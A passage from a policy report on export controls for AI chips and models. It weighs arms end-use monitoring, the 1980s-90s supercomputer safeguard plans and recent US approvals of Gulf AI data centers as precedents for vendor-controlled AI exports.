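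Regulators would also need to know how seriously to take a report. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline was minor. An agreed scale might have spared Anthropic's customers more than two weeks without the model, if someone other than the vendor had done the scoring.

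### When the buyer's law and the vendor's rules conflict

The law of the buyer's country overrides the vendor's usage policy. The policy is part of a contract, and courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that break mandatory law. In practice, though, users often have to follow the policy because the vendor controls what the model will do.

If the law merely permits something the vendor forbids, the vendor's rule applies. A Malaysian security firm may be legally allowed to write exploits for authorized tests, but usually no law requires Anthropic to help it.

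If a country's law forbids something the vendor requires, the vendor has to change its service or leave. For instance, a country might prohibit hospitals from letting a foreign company store patients' data for 30 days. The new arrangement for storing data with the customer is partly a concession to such rules.

The hardest conflict arises when local law requires something the vendor refuses to do, such as switching off a filter for the police. A court can order the vendor's local subsidiary to comply, as the Delhi court ordered SAP's, but the subsidiary may be unable to change the filter. The vendor can also withdraw from the country. If a US export order forbids what the local court demands, the vendor will probably obey the US order.

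Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) favors controls on who can query advanced models and how much. But it warns US-aligned countries to be careful about basing their security on an AI stack they do not control, because US policy has been unpredictable. A buyer that wants stricter rules than the vendor's can impose them fairly easily by putting its own filter between its users and the model, but it has no comparable way to loosen the vendor's rules.

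## What have end-use checks on exported arms achieved?

The United States has checked on exported weapons for about thirty years. In peacetime, its officials can say where most of the sensitive ones are. They fall behind on these checks in wartime, and they seldom learn how anyone has used the weapons, which is what vendor-controlled AI exports are supposed to reveal.

### Two programs for arms

Both US programs for arms rest on the Arms Export Control Act. *Northern Triangle* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that a 1996 amendment to the act requires the President to monitor exported weapons. As far as practicable, the monitoring must give "reasonable assurance" that recipients keep the weapons secure, do not pass them on without permission, and use them only for the agreed purposes.

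The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers commercial sales, in which an American company sells weapons to a foreign buyer under a license from the department. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy staff of the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls manages the program. The directorate compares the names on license applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities and selects some transactions to check. Embassy staff then typically ask the buyer whether it placed the order, and check that it exists and has a plausible need for the goods. They can do this before the department issues the license, between licensing and shipment, or after delivery, when they can also ask to see the goods and where the buyer keeps them.

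The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs Golden Sentry, a program covering weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments. Department staff at US embassies carry out the checks. For most equipment they do only routine monitoring, which requires them to observe at least one item, or group of items, in the country each quarter, and they can do this during other business. GAO auditors watched one such check, in which embassy staff visiting a foreign base saw American helicopters undergoing maintenance and later reported noticing no violation.

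Sensitive weapons, such as shoulder-fired Stinger missiles and some night vision devices, get enhanced monitoring. To decide whether a weapon qualifies, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which administers Golden Sentry, considers whether an unauthorized transfer would expose critical military technology or compromise built-in encryption, and whether terrorists could easily carry and hide the weapon (*Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update*, 2026). For most of these weapons, US inspectors must certify the storage site before delivery. Embassy staff then record every item by serial number, and each year they recount all the items and inspect the site.

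The Pentagon can also decide, case by case, to monitor a weapon electronically or keep it in US custody. The buyer pays for these extra controls. A missile that American personnel guard on a foreign base is a fairly close military equivalent of a chip in a vendor-run data center, but most exported weapons go into the buyer's own storerooms.

### What a 27 percent failure rate means

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the State Department started more than 390 Blue Lantern checks in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before. It closed more than 350 checks and judged 27 percent of them unfavorable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the official figures by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* put the previous year's unfavorable rate at more than one-third.

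| Reason for an unfavorable result | Cases in 2025 | Cases in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 | 32 |
| Unreliable party or damaging information about it | 29 | 27 |
| Staff could not confirm the order or the delivery | 20 | 10 |
| Staff could not confirm that the party exists | 9 | 1 |
| No secure storage | 5 | 11 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, while 27 percent of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one.

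The 27 percent rate of unfavorable checks is not the share of American arms exports that go astray. Some checks take place before the goods leave the United States, when nobody has had a chance to divert them. A check can also be unfavorable because the buyer has a weak lock on its storeroom. And the State Department chooses transactions that already look suspicious, so the results are weak evidence about the ones it doesn't check.

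The targeting matters a great deal because the department checks so few transactions. It handles on the order of 20,000 license applications a year, so 390 checks would cover about 2 percent. Suppose 27 percent of those 390 checks, or about 105, turn out badly. If the department's suspicions were perfect and it had found every bad transaction, the overall rate would be about half a percent:

105 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.005

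If its suspicions were no better than chance, 27 percent of transactions, or 5,400, would be bad. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm that.

The department could find out by also checking some deliveries at random. If 1 percent of deliveries involved diversion, and a check always caught it, the chance that 300 random checks would find none is:

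0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Three hundred clean results would be good evidence that the rate was below 1 percent. That is nearly as many checks as Blue Lantern makes in a year, but BIS could do the same for AI chips and learn whether the rate is low, which its targeted checks cannot show.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The unfavorable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent to 50 percent in 2025, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of new checks, or about 16, so a few cases could produce the whole increase.

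### Counting weapons in a war

Enhanced monitoring was very hard to carry out in wartime Ukraine. The Pentagon suspended the checks in February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion. Thousands of sensitive weapons entered the country over the next few months, and US staff carried out very few inventories. In July, US staff began counting weapons at supply hubs in a neighboring country. From November, they and the Ukrainian armed forces widely used barcode scanners.

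The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that Ukraine had received sensitive weapons worth about $1.699 billion by June 2, 2023, and that inventories were overdue for more than $1.005 billion of them. In a statistical sample of 303 items from the Pentagon's database, American staff had inventoried 15 inside Ukraine and 47 in a neighboring country, Ukrainian personnel had inventoried 73, and inventories of 192 were overdue. The evaluators blamed the delays on a shortage of staff, limits on where those staff could travel, and a database that was not kept accurate.

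A weapon whose inventory is overdue is not necessarily missing. The evaluators did not try to determine whether any weapons had been diverted, and Defense One (2024) reported in August that the Inspector General had found no systematic diversion of key weapons in Ukraine. This is moderately reassuring, though investigators are less likely to notice diversion without an accurate list of what should be there.

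Eleven months later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of items with overdue inventories had fallen from 60 percent to 12 percent in a year, although the weapons were now worth $2.61 billion. Better American procedures helped, as did a rule change that let Ukraine count its own weapons and report the results. Ukraine's reports did not always match the Pentagon's database.

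So the improvement depended partly on trusting Ukraine, the party under inspection. That was sensible, since Ukraine badly wanted the weapons to keep coming and American staff could not safely visit the front. But GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Pentagon had not formally assessed how well its modified approach worked. A vendor that relies on readings from a buyer's own computers is in a similar position, although a chip, unlike a Javelin missile, can cryptographically sign its reports.

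Weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries remained hard to track. The Pentagon had no inventory data for 30 percent of the sensitive American weapons that other governments had passed on. Those governments needed the State Department's consent for each transfer, but the department often did not tell the Pentagon when it had consented. According to Defense One, Pentagon officials sometimes learned of such transfers only when the weapons reached the Ukrainian border. AI chips also change hands several times before anyone uses them, and whoever approves a resale may not tell the people who have to check it.

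In Israel, monitoring of sensitive American weapons got worse after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed this monitoring in *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). According to the Dayton Daily News, only 44 percent of the items available for inspection had up-to-date reviews by November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war. The embassy's monitoring office blamed the fighting and a lack of staff. Noury (2025), in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, reports that officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because much of the equipment was already in use.

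| Country and date | Sensitive items with overdue checks |
|---|---|
| Ukraine, February 2023 | 87% |
| Ukraine, June 2023 | 60% |
| Ukraine, May 2024 | 12% |
| Israel, before October 2023 | 31% |
| Israel, November 2024 | 56% |

The Israeli figures leave out weapons that were unavailable for inspection, so the two countries' figures are not strictly comparable. But even before the war, checks on nearly a third of the available items in Israel were late. Neither of the bodies that oversee the monitoring office had inspected it. An inspection might have revealed the problem sooner.

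### Possession and use

All these numbers concern possession, which an inspector verifies by finding an item, matching its serial number and checking the locks. Verifying use requires finding out what a soldier fired the weapon at or, for a chip, what it computed and for whom.

According to GAO's Northern Triangle report, the US government gave Guatemala 220 Jeeps between 2013 and 2018 for task forces that fought drug trafficking, mostly near the borders. On August 31, 2018, the Guatemalan government allegedly sent seven of the Jeeps to intimidate US and international organizations, and the Pentagon concluded that they were there to intimidate US embassy officials. The Defense and State Departments eventually reviewed at least five allegations of misuse but had initially recorded only one in their tracking documents, so they could not look for a pattern.

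The Jeeps came from a counter-narcotics program that, according to officials, did not require monitoring. But a routine Golden Sentry visit might not have caught the misuse either. Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry checks whether the recipient still has the equipment and has protected it properly, but not how the recipient uses it. In a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2022), the department said US personnel are "unlikely to observe any misuse" because visits do not include watching the equipment in operation. The department relies mainly on reports from outsiders to detect misuse.

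GAO argued that a program designed this way may not meet the legal standard of reasonable assurance, and recommended that the Pentagon evaluate it. By September 2024, the Pentagon was working with the State Department on a study.

As a precedent for AI, arms monitoring supports the idea that a government can keep track of valuable hardware in foreign hands, at some expense and with long gaps, but offers very little support for the idea that it can monitor what the owner does with the hardware. It may be unreasonable to expect more, since the law says "to the extent practicable", and American officers can count Guatemalan Jeeps but can't ride along in every one.

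Visits sometimes reveal more than whether the recipient still has the equipment. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes an embassy officer who noticed markings on American vehicles, which suggested that the recipient had given the vehicles to an unauthorized unit. Elsewhere, officers counted night vision devices and found some missing. By February 2025, the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations, many of which embassy staff had detected. It had learned of 15 from recipients who reported themselves and 12 from the news or social media.

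Misuse also counts as a violation only if the agreement clearly limits use. In one case, a country seemed to be using an American aircraft for an unauthorized purpose, but the State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use. A contract for exported AI could easily have the same flaw. For instance, a clause allowing "government purposes" would cover use by both a tax office and a secret police force.

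### What happens after a violation

Finding a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. GAO found that the State Department had no set procedure or deadlines for investigating the incidents the Pentagon was tracking. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier. In one case, an adversary had reportedly obtained an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on file. The responsible official had not investigated, yet the tracker listed the case as closed. Another official could not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization.

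Recipients have seldom faced serious consequences. Since 2019, the State Department has reported three violations to Congress. GAO chose 12 incidents for closer study, each involving a different country, and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. Some of those sales may well have been justified, since allegations aren't proof and losing a night vision device is little reason to deny an ally air defenses. But for 10 of the 12 incidents, the department had no record of its findings or actions, so officials considering a new sale could not easily have taken the results into account.

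Misuse has had even less effect on sales. The Pentagon said that, since 2012, the State Department had not told it to pause, reduce or cancel any government arms sale because of an investigation into misuse, according to a letter from three members of Congress reproduced in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*. The State Department has, however, acted on other kinds of violation. After one unauthorized transfer, it paused security assistance to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars.

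Embassy staff might also fail to report badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country, a defense official told GAO. They often try to get the problem fixed first, for example by asking for a better lock. That may be the best way to protect the devices, but it leaves Washington with records that understate the problems. A vendor's local sales office would be similarly tempted not to report problems with a large customer.

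### Do the checks deter?

Officials value these programs for more than catching violations. Blue Lantern's stated aims include reducing the risk of diversion and building confidence and cooperation among trade partners. On this view, a check that finds no violations may still have succeeded, if the buyer followed the rules because it expected to be checked.

There is some evidence that buyers cooperate with end-use checks. Ukraine agreed to count most of its sensitive weapons every quarter, and partner governments themselves reported 15 of the incidents in the Pentagon's tracker. But refusals to cooperate with Blue Lantern rose by 72 percent in 2025, while the number of new checks rose by only about a third. Some buyers may have refused because they had something to hide, and others just because they found the questions a nuisance.

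The evidence on deterrence is much thinner. To measure it, the State Department would have to compare similar buyers who faced different chances of a check, and the published figures do not allow this. A rough calculation gives some idea of the odds. If the department checked 2 percent of transactions at random, a broker who diverted ten shipments would have this chance of facing at least one check:

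1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Targeting makes a check more likely for a broker with a bad reputation but less likely for one who has just set up a clean-looking shell company.

Deterrence also depends on the likely penalty. After an unfavorable check, the State Department can deny a company's license, put it on the watch list or refer it for enforcement, any of which could ruin a small arms broker. But a government that buys billions of dollars' worth of weapons can reasonably expect the sales to continue. Blue Lantern therefore probably deters companies better than Golden Sentry deters governments. This is more encouraging for AI exports to private cloud companies than for exports to national data centers owned by American allies.

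### BIS's checks on civilian technology

Neither arms program covers AI chips. They are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, so the Bureau of Industry and Security does its own end-use checks. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a license decision, and the other 1,786 were visits or inquiries after shipment.

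BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly six checks per 100 applications. BIS can also check goods that needed no license, so it may have verified fewer than 6 percent of licensed exports, and its rate may be less far above Blue Lantern's than it appears.

BIS officers at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS has had only about a dozen such officers in recent years. With twelve, the workload would be:

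1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135 checks per officer

That is more than one check every two working days, for officers who also have to travel. The officer in Singapore has covered most of Southeast Asia. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" of its enforcement staff in 2026, which should help.

These officers check everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to machine tools, so AI chips account for only some of the visits. But chips are easier to inspect than missiles in a war zone, because they tend to sit together in large buildings with good records. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 125 standard servers of eight chips each, and an officer could match the servers' serial numbers against the sales records in a day or two.

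But counting servers would not reveal a new Chinese tenant, for whom the November rule may require a license. The officer would have to find the tenant in the data center's customer records, which is more like auditing a bank than counting missiles. Few export control officers have the time, and some may not have the training.

BIS also needs the host government's permission to visit. China's commerce ministry arranges checks there, and it long delayed many of them. In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for these checks. If a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put that company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which can cut off most such purchases. By that December, Chinese officials had allowed enough checks for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese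 companies off the Unverified List. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian entities to the Entity List.

This is better evidence that pressure works than anything in the record of the arms programs. The penalty was clear, had a deadline, and fell on companies that could complain to their own government. But the pressure only secured visits, which have the same limits in China as anywhere else. The US government's early experiments with supervised supercomputers also relied heavily on such visits.

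### What continuous reporting would add

Electronic reports from the equipment would fix the most common failure in these audits, which is that nobody did the count on time. If an inspector counts a data center's chips once a year and a thief takes some on a random day, the theft goes unnoticed for an average of six months. If every chip had to send a signed report each day, the vendor would notice within about a day. The vendor can also cover every connected chip without sending anyone into a war zone, whereas a visiting officer might check only a few sites.

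AI chips suit remote monitoring better than most weapons do. A chip makes money for its owner only when it is running, usually on a network, while a missile is kept in storage, switched off. The Pentagon's barcode scanners speed up missile counts, but someone still has to stand next to the missile to use them.

Visits would still be necessary because a chip stops reporting whether it is broken, stored in a cupboard or stolen. On the earlier estimate, a customer with 1,000 H100s might lose up to 90 a year to faults, which would leave the vendor with nearly two a week to account for. The vendor could ask customers to return broken chips, and reserve inspections for those who too often failed to do so. Inspectors could also check that nobody had tampered with the equipment that produces the reports.

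The seven Guatemalan Jeeps were supposed to be in Zacapa, in the east of the country. A tracking device on each would have shown that they had gone somewhere else, and probably prompted questions the same day. Much of the misuse consisted of taking the Jeeps to the wrong place. A customer can misuse an AI chip without moving it, and location tracking would not reveal that.

A vendor that runs the data center sees more than the Pentagon does when it checks exported arms, but the vendor may still rely on outsiders to report misuse, as the Pentagon does and as Microsoft did with Unit 8200's phone recordings.

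More data would also mean more alerts to investigate. The State Department left 23 cases open for more than three years when the Pentagon was tracking only 158 incidents. A network of several million chips could produce that many alerts within hours. An export contract could deal with the simpler alerts by copying BIS's deadlines. For example, if a customer failed to account within 30 days for a chip that was not reporting, the vendor could stop supplying replacements, and after 60 days it could stop renewing the licenses on the customer's other chips.

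## What happened when computers were exported under supervision?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States let some foreign buyers have supercomputers only if they logged their users, kept certain people out and admitted inspectors. Since 2024, it has attached similar conditions to AI data centers in the Persian Gulf. The supercomputer rules gave the government nearly every power that supporters of vendor-controlled exports now want, but officials used few of them, and ordinary computers soon outperformed the machines the rules covered. The Gulf data centers have better supervisors, because American companies run many of them, but the government began relaxing the conditions before there was much public evidence of whether they worked.

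### Rules for a supercomputer

In the 1980s, the United States and Japan made nearly all of the world's fastest computers, so the two governments could restrict sales by acting together. They worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons and missiles or to break codes. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) dates the US-Japanese arrangement, the "Supercomputer Regime", to 1984.

A buyer in a country such as China, India or Russia had to sign a security safeguard plan. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms from the 2000s. The computer had to run software that kept out unauthorized users and recorded what authorized users did. The buyer's security staff vetted each user, changed passwords at unpredictable intervals and kept the logs for at least two years. They also inspected programs when necessary and removed any that broke the license conditions.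 Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria needed US permission to use the computer, and nobody could run programs on it remotely without approval. US officials could arrive at short notice and analyze any software on the computer.

The export regulations of the 1990s listed more possible safeguards. The exporter might have to station its representatives at the site, or keep them readily available, to guide the buyer's security staff. The security staff could stop a program mid-run and examine its output.

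Most of the people with these duties worked for the buyer, which was a weakness. A research institute's security officer was supposed to stop the institute's own scientists from doing work their government might badly want. The exporter's representatives could help an honest officer but could do much less about a dishonest one.

The plan also distinguished between people who could create, load or run a program and people who could only enter data into an approved one, as a bank clerk does, and it applied the strictest terms to the first group. The same distinction would be useful for AI exports, since a customer with full use of 1,000 chips can do far more than someone typing questions into a hosted chatbot.

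For most commercial buyers, BIS asked only for a signed certification. The export rules still required a safeguard plan in August 2026, according to the copy kept by CustomsMobile. Exporters must also still report shipments of high-performance computers to the same group of countries, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

### A Cray for the monsoon

The best-known test of these safeguards was a sale to India. In the mid-1980s, the Indian government wanted a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and American officials feared that the machine could help it design weapons. After long negotiations, the United States agreed in 1987 to sell the X-MP/14, which had only one processor. The computer went to a new weather forecasting center in New Delhi.

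The terms of supervision are known only from reports, but they seem to have followed the usual pattern, with limits on who could use the machine and for what, and Cray's staff nearby. The sale led to no known scandal. Weather forecasting is unusually easy to supervise because the forecast runs at the same hours every day and takes about the same time, so a large unexplained job would stand out. A cloud company with hundreds of customers would be harder to supervise because it has no such routine.

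The controls also helped push India to build its own supercomputers. India's request for a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed, and in 1988 the government set up a center to develop its own machines. The first, the Param, appeared in 1991. The Param series used American microprocessors, according to a 1998 GAO report, and India could buy these fairly easily. US Energy Department officials believed that the machines ran at about 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but India had refused to let them test one.

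### How ordinary computers caught up

India's approach worked because the parts kept getting faster. By the mid-1990s, engineers could connect many ordinary processors to do the work of one specially built machine. Some computers were also designed to let owners add processors without the vendor's help or knowledge. A buyer could in theory import a machine below the legal limit and then upgrade it past that limit, although the agencies GAO asked had no evidence that any country of concern had done so.

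In a 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, Stanford University researchers concluded that export controls on a computer would fail once its makers had sold it openly for two years. One reason was that when owners replace their machines, the vendor may not know where the old ones go. A vendor that rents out its machines avoids this problem.

According to the study, exports of computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that figure was expected to reach 7,000 by 1997. In January 1996, the Clinton administration began allowing exports of computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Exports to military buyers there still required a license starting at 2,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer export licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997.

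GAO thought the government had given up on control too soon. The Stanford study contained no data showing that control was impossible and no estimate of what it would cost. American companies' subsidiaries dominated overseas sales, and the few Japanese and European competitors faced export controls of their own. According to one US official, Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. GAO found in 2000 that the government had relaxed controls based on manufacturers' forecasts of their next mass-produced processors, before they had sold any.

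But the limits kept rising. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that in January 2002 the President raised the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Compared with the 1996 limit for civilian buyers, that was an increase of:

190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27 times in six years

This is a doubling about every 15 months. The United States kept a lead of several years over foreign computer makers, but its own mass-market products exceeded its export limits much sooner.

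AI chips may face a milder version of this problem. Nvidia's A100, its leading data center chip of 2020, rates 4,992 TPP. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia began selling to video game players in 2022, rates about 5,285. But a gaming card has much less memory and a slower connection to other chips, so thousands of them make a poor substitute for a modern AI cluster. Controls on very large training runs could therefore last longer than the old controls on supercomputers did, though controls on running a modest model probably won't.

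GAO also asked the government to consider physically modifying exported computers so that buyers could not upgrade them. CNAS now proposes chip locks for a similar purpose.

### Seventeen computers for a weapons laboratory

The 1996 change left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, and so whether they needed a license. Companies often lacked the information to tell, especially in China.

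Soon afterward, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per computer. That was less than an hour's revenue for IBM, which took in about $82 billion that year. Another American company, Silicon Graphics, had sold four machines to a second Russian weapons laboratory in 1996. It pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a fine of about $1 million.

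The sales drew wide attention after Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted in January 1997 that his country had obtained American supercomputers. Inspections and usage logs were safeguards that came with export licenses. They had little chance of revealing these sales, because the exporters had shipped without licenses and the laboratories had signed no safeguard plans.

A vendor that had to run the machines itself would have been much harder to fool, because its staff would have had to work inside a closed nuclear city. But vendor control would have helped only if it had been compulsory, as AI Frontiers' argument about unsupervised hardware sales implies.

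### What inspectors could establish

Congress responded with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia, and the government had ten days to object. After shipment, the department had to visit each of these computers, a check called a post-shipment verification.

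GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the first results. In fiscal year 1998, exporters shipped 390 computers that required a visit, and the department completed 104 of those visits, or 27 percent. The law set no deadline for the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unverified computers had gone to China, which did not allow these visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

The department told Congress that all 104 visits had been favorable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or license exception. That total excluded one check because it was still in progress, but GAO found that this check had detected the possible diversion of two computers to a military user.

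The visits had some value, because a buyer that expected one had a reason not to move a large, expensive supercomputer to a weapons plant. But GAO concluded in a 1998 report that the visits established only where a computer was. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories said that a buyer could easily conceal what it was doing with the machine, and that the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. Specialists could have learned more from the computer's internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive.

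Under the safeguard plans, license conditions could allow officials to inspect a computer on short notice, review its software, and even monitor it electronically from a distance, which is close to what supporters of vendor control want for AI. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring to be ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

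The exporters weren't keeping close track either. One company reported only one of its several resellers to the government, and some of its buyers resold the machines to users it could not identify. Another described the end use of several overseas sales as "resale". A third did better by contractually requiring its resellers to identify the final users and get signed statements from them.

GAO titled a 2004 report on such visits *Post-Shipment Verification Provides Limited Assurance That Dual-Use Items Are Being Properly Used*. The finding that the logs went unread is probably the most useful one for AI exports, because 1990s technology did not cause the problem. BIS could have access to every Gulf data center's records and still leave them unread. A vendor at least has to read its own usage records to bill its customers.

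### Approving a data center in advance

In October 2024, BIS created a program for AI data centers in countries whose buyers need a license for advanced chips, excluding China and others under a US arms embargo. An approved operator, called a validated end user, can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

In exchange, the operator accepts closer supervision than most supercomputer buyers did. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lists what an applicant must provide, including its current and potential customers, its dealings with blacklisted companies, its physical security and cybersecurity plans, and an estimate of the computing power each use will need. The applicant's government must also give the US government assurances about safe and secure use. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments review the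 application together.

An approved operator must report to BIS twice a year. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, these reports cover the chips it holds, how it is using its computing power, who its customers are, and what they use that power for. The operator must also admit US inspectors, and may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. BIS can cap the computing power it provides to countries of concern, a condition that predates the November 2026 rule on remote access by two years.

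The program therefore includes direct questions about how the chips are used, which the supercomputer visits seldom established. But the operator supplies most of the answers, and the rule lets an applicant withhold its customer list if the law forbids disclosure. The program also doesn't require vendor control. A foreign company can buy its chips outright, run them itself and still qualify if it accepts the reports and inspections.

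BIS can withdraw a company's approved status. It has run an older version of the program for companies in China and India, including the Chinese factories of the South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2025, it announced that it would withdraw those factories' status, and it later moved to annual approvals. Losing this status would hurt a data center most when it was about to buy new chips, but would do little to stop it from using the chips it already had.

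The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have added baseline security requirements for validated end users, with some requirements starting in January 2026, according to JD Supra.

### Microsoft and G42

The best-known Gulf arrangement began before this program existed. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42's earlier work with Chinese companies worried members of Congress.

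Microsoft and G42 announced a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible use, worked out in consultation with both governments. The companies have described it publicly in general terms. According to press reports, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises.

Microsoft's arrangement in the UAE resembles a vendor-controlled bundle more closely than anything in the supercomputer era. Microsoft supplies the chips, cloud software and models, runs its own data centers there, and can close an account. Its contract also includes a penalty that does not depend on an Emirati court. However, Microsoft owns part of the customer it is supposed to police. Smith's seat on the customer's board should help Microsoft learn about problems early, but the investment gives it a reason to settle them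 quietly.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE. It said the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September, in the form of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Each GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, so the actual number of GB300s is much smaller.

### The 2025 deals and their terms

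President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced much larger projects. The UAE would host an AI campus that could eventually use five gigawatts of power. Humain, a new company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, would build data centers in the kingdom with chips from Nvidia and others. In November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy chips for themselves, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

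The table shows what outsiders can know about each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Chips or power | Who runs the machines | How the terms are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in place and 60,400 more approved by late 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft published the numbers, but not the full license conditions |
| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Mostly American companies | Press reports |
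| Stargate UAE, the campus's first large project | One gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle, in a data center that G42 builds | Company announcements |
| G42's own purchases, November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | G42 | The Commerce Department announced the limit, but not the detailed conditions |
| Humain's own purchases, November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Humain | Same as for G42 |

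The reported split between American companies and G42 suggests that the US government preferred American operators. But G42 and Humain can themselves run the chips they buy, so these purchases are supervised sales rather than vendor-controlled exports. The government depends on the two companies to watch their own customers.

G42 built a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says the system controls access to the chips and helps it meet US security requirements. It has strong reasons to make the system work, since it could lose billions of dollars' worth of future chips over a serious violation. But a buyer that builds and runs its own monitoring system is in much the same position as a research institute's security officer overseeing the institute's supercomputer. Outsiders would need an independent audit to judge the system, and the published terms don't guarantee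 them one.

### From conditions to license-free access

In July 2026, eight months after the approvals for G42 and Humain, the United States relaxed its rules for the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets approved buyers there receive advanced chips without a license. They fall into three groups:

| Buyers | Terms |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No expiry date. State-owned companies and contractors are not included |
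| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Access expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

The rule does not limit the number of chips. It also does not require the twice-yearly customer reports that BIS requires of validated end users, although unpublished government or company agreements may still impose similar duties. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and decides within 30 days whether to add a buyer to the list. The rule gives no formal role to the Defense and Energy Departments, which review applications from validated end users.

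BIS justified the change partly by citing the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. It also cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its help in Operation Epic Fury, a US campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) presents the change as a boost to relations with an increasingly important ally. Those may be good reasons to reward the UAE, but its help against Iran is not evidence of whether G42 checks its tenants.

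Critics fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. The July rule does not give G42 a free hand, because buyers on the list must still obey the separate rules on end use. Since November, those have included the limit of 12 million TPP on what a data center may provide to Chinese companies without a license. If G42 bought 35,000 chips with at least the B200's rating of 36,000 TPP, that limit would be at most:

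12,000,000 ÷ (35,000 × 36,000) ≈ 1 percent of their computing power

The critics therefore worry mostly about whether anyone would notice a breach. A Chinese tenant that hid behind a broker could use more than 1 percent, and G42's own staff would be best placed to find out.

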